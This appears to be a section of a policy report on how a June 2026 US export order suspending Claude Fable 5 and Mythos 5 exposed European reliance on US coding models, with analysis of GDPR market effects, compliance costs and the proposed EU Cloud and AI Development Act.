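In June 2026 European developers lost access to a leading coding model because of a US export control order, not European law. Anthropic received the order, which covered Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5, on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

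Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, including Americans, because it could not check users' nationality in real time, according to *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026). Its other models stayed available.

The government feared that attackers could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic said officials had given only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Developers make similar requests of coding assistants every day. Anthropic also said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any such technique.

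The government first let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It relaxed the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, including through the API and Claude Code (*Fable's Return and Fallout*). The interruption had lasted 19 days.

Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test its most advanced models before release and to assign research teams to the government's priorities. Bove called the result an "uneasy truce" and noted a continuing risk that the government could switch the models off again (*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). GovAI now thinks US national security concerns may limit European access to the most advanced models more than regulation does.

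European governments had no part in the decision. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, points out that the US could act overnight "with absolutely no European say at all". It also reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had spent weeks asking Anthropic for access to Mythos.

Full compliance with the GDPR would not have prevented the insurer from losing Fable on 12 June. A data processing agreement or a transfer basis does not oblige a foreign government to let the provider keep supplying the model. Hosting the model in a European region would not have helped either, because the order concerned who used the model, regardless of where it ran.

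The GDPR requires an organisation to keep its systems for processing personal data available and resilient, but a developer's loss of one coding model did not make policyholders' records any less available. DORA, the EU's resilience rules for financial firms, is more relevant because it requires the insurer to plan how it would leave an outside IT service that supports a critical function. A coding assistant will not always support such a function.

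*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls might let a US company keep some of its staff working under a future order, but they would be of little use in Lyon, where nearly every developer is a foreign national under US law.

The insurer's best protection was a second approved model. Developers could have switched to Claude Opus the same evening, or to an open-weight model if they feared an order against all of Anthropic's models.

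### Market shares since the GDPR

European cloud providers lost market share after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, which suggests that the law did not give them a large advantage. Their share of the European market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has changed little since, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers' Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 70%.

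European cloud companies more than tripled their revenue in Europe between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion, so their share fell from 29% to 15%. That 15% is about €9 billion. If they had kept their 29% share, they would have earned nearly €18 billion.

John Dinsdale, an analyst at Synergy, attributes the gap to scale. The US companies invest about €10 billion in Europe every quarter, and no European company comes close. He expects most European providers to keep serving local customers with particular needs. Data protection may well be one of those needs, and it may have helped stop the decline in 2022, two years after *Schrems II*. The figures can't prove that, or show what would have happened without the GDPR, but they make it unlikely that data protection law has given European providers a large advantage.

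*European Public AI*, a policy brief for the Bertelsmann Foundation (Tarkowski and Sieker, 2026), cites an estimate that Europeans spend €264 billion a year on cloud and software services, 83% of it with US providers. By June 2025, developers had trained 33 AI models with more than 10²⁵ calculations each, a common threshold for a large model. Only two came from Europe, both from Mistral.

None of these figures separates coding assistants from other software. Europe may depend more on US suppliers for coding assistants than the brand names suggest, since JetBrains and other European tool makers also buy models from US companies.

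Differences in investment explain much of the gap between American and European AI models. In 2024, private investment in AI was $109 billion in the United States and $19 billion in the EU. The GDPR may have discouraged some European investment, but American developers that serve Europeans have to follow it too.

Price does not explain why a European buyer would choose an American model. In the earlier example, the month's work cost $25.56 per developer with Mistral Large 4 in Europe and $215.60 with Claude Opus 5 in an EU region. A team that pays about eight times as much presumably expects better work or less trouble. The usual 10% surcharge for choosing a region is not a direct cost of the GDPR, because Anthropic adds the same surcharge for processing only in the United States.

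### Who can afford to comply

The work of assessing a tool doesn't grow much with the number of users, so the burden is greatest for small companies. If a full assessment takes 100 hours of staff and legal time at €100 an hour, a small company spends roughly the same €10,000 as a large one.

| Number of developers | Cost per developer |
|---|---|
| 5 | €2,000 |
| 40 | €250 |
| 1,000 | €10 |

A company with five developers can avoid most of this compliance work by keeping customer data away from the assistant and writing a one-page record. If it can't, it has a good reason to choose the supplier whose documents are easiest to check. That is often a large US company with a standard agreement, recent audit reports and a European subsidiary. A small host in Leipzig may offer better protection but lack the attestation that a hospital needs.

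Research on websites supports this concern. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside technology companies that more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the websites used 15% fewer of these companies for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small ones, so market concentration rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained relative share. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it persisted in advertising. The findings may not carry over to coding assistants, because buyers consider a contract far more carefully than website owners consider a tracking script.

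Regulators could reduce the disadvantage for small companies by publishing assessments of widely used tools. At present, thousands of employers each review the same Copilot agreement, and a five-person company has to pay for much the same review as a bank.

The GDPR can also help a smaller European supplier when a customer has a specific reason to avoid data transfers. The clinics that buy the Leipzig firm's software might accept a weaker model if fewer companies handle their data. That gives European hosts a market among hospitals, public bodies and some insurers, but a developer with a repository of synthetic data has little reason to pay for the same protection.

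### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission wants to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers through public spending and more data centres. It proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) on 3 June, nine days before the order against Fable. In the explanatory text, the Commission writes that the Data Privacy Framework deals with data transfers but "does not remove sovereignty concerns". It specifically mentions the risk that a decision in another country could interrupt a service.

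To expand capacity, the Commission aims to at least triple the EU's data centres by 2030 and to meet the EU's needs by 2035. It also wants operators to be able to get all their permits within 18 months. The extra capacity could matter more to developers than any purchasing rule, since suppliers need processors in Europe to offer a European region.

For public buyers, the Act would create four levels of assurance for cloud services. Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026) summarises them:

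| Level | Main requirements | Who assesses the service |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider established in the EU; customer data stay in the EU | The provider |
| 2 | Infrastructure and staff in the EU; safeguards against foreign access and influence | An independent auditor |
| 3 | Generally no foreign control of the provider or relevant subcontractors; staff generally EU citizens | An independent auditor |
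| 4 | No foreign control; effective control over critical software and supply chains | An independent auditor |

Public bodies would need at least level 1. For activities that help preserve public order, such as policing or parts of healthcare, a national risk assessment would set the required level at 2, 3 or 4. If a body then had to change provider, it would have up to 12 months to move.

If a hosted coding assistant counts as a cloud service under the final text, the levels could divide providers quite sharply. A US company with a European subsidiary and full EU processing might reach level 1, and perhaps level 2. It could not reach level 3 unless the Commission recognised the United States as a country whose companies qualify. Mistral could also have difficulty reaching level 3 with any model it runs on Google's servers.

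A public buyer could depart from these requirements if no recognised service was adequate, if a similar tender in the past year had drawn no suitable bids, or if the cost would be disproportionate. Buyers might well use the first exception for coding models if American models stay clearly better.

When authorities compare bids for innovative cloud services and AI systems, the Act would also require them to give some credit for a bidder's contribution to the European industry, but this could not decide the contract. Member states would aim to award at least 25% of their cloud and AI purchasing to innovative small and medium-sized companies.

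Private companies would face few direct duties. Those in critical sectors such as energy, banking and health could carry out similar assessments voluntarily, and the Commission could later require them in particular circumstances. Insurance is not one of those sectors, so the Act would probably affect the insurer in Lyon mainly through its public clients.

None of this is law yet. EPRS's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, still described the Act as a proposal on 18 November. Parliament and the Council have to agree on a text, which would apply one year after it enters into force. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that members of Parliament want the Act to increase Europe's control over essential technology and help its companies compete.

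Procurement law already treats American and Chinese bidders differently. The United States has signed the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, so a ministry generally can't reject a covered American bid just because of where it comes from. China hasn't signed it, and in *Kolin* (C-652/22) the Court of Justice held in 2024 that bidders from countries without such an agreement with the EU can't demand equal treatment. These rules don't bind the insurer, which may prefer a European supplier for any commercial reason.

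The Data Act already makes it easier to leave a cloud provider. It gives customers a right to switch, and from 12 January 2027 providers may no longer charge them for switching. But this does little to help a team whose instructions and tests suit one particular model.

### Should public buyers prefer European suppliers?

The Fable episode is a strong argument for giving European providers some preference, because a foreign government removed a product from the whole market within hours, without warning even to American customers. Public contracts could also give European companies the steady income they need to invest, which the GDPR has not provided. Data held by a company under European control are also harder for a foreign authority to demand, though OVHcloud's dispute in Ontario shows that this protection has limits.

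Foreign suppliers object to losing access to the market. On 8 June business groups representing companies from Australia, Canada, Japan, the UK, the US and other countries wrote to EU ministers about the Act. CCIA's *Joint statement by international industry associations* (2026) stresses their members' long-standing investments in Europe and Europe's tradition of open regulation. EPRS notes that critics, most of them from outside the EU, consider the proposal discriminatory. These critics have a commercial interest, but a rule based on ownership could still exclude a Japanese or Canadian company that poses little risk.

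Some of the drawbacks of preferring European providers would fall on public buyers. If a ministry's developers had to use a weaker model, they might work more slowly or miss faults that a better one would detect. The preference could also protect European companies that have no particular reason to improve. An authority that buys from Mistral still depends on processors designed abroad.

Some supporters of European technology think the Act is too weak. Warso and Irion (2026) argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that the Act is more likely to preserve the current market than to change it. About 70% of public activities would stay at level 1 without a full risk assessment, and level 2 would allow "sovereign cloud" products that involve the large US companies.

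Warso and Irion also found that the Act restricts foreign companies' use of "service-generated data" to train AI, but does not clearly extend this restriction to all customer data. This matters for coding assistants because prompts and source code come from the customer, so a public body would still need a training ban in its contract. They recommend requiring the public body's explicit authorisation for any such training.

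Tarkowski and Sieker want governments to fund open models as public infrastructure, with open licences and public oversight. They don't expect Europe to build every part of the technology itself. For coding, such funding would have one clear advantage over a purchasing preference, because anyone could download the resulting model, including a five-person company that never bids for a public contract. But it would be expensive, and developers might not choose the model. Funding is uncertain even for the current proposal. In its opinion *Cloud and AI Development Act*, the EESC, the EU's advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, asks for the financing to be secured "rather than assumed".

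Requiring a working alternative would address the Fable problem more directly than preferring providers of one nationality. The Act only tells authorities to consider using several suppliers, while Warso and Irion would make this the default. A ministry could then use the best American model for ordinary code, as long as it had also tested a European-hosted open model on the same repositories and kept the contract ready. With that preparation, its developers would have lost at most an evening's work on 12 June.
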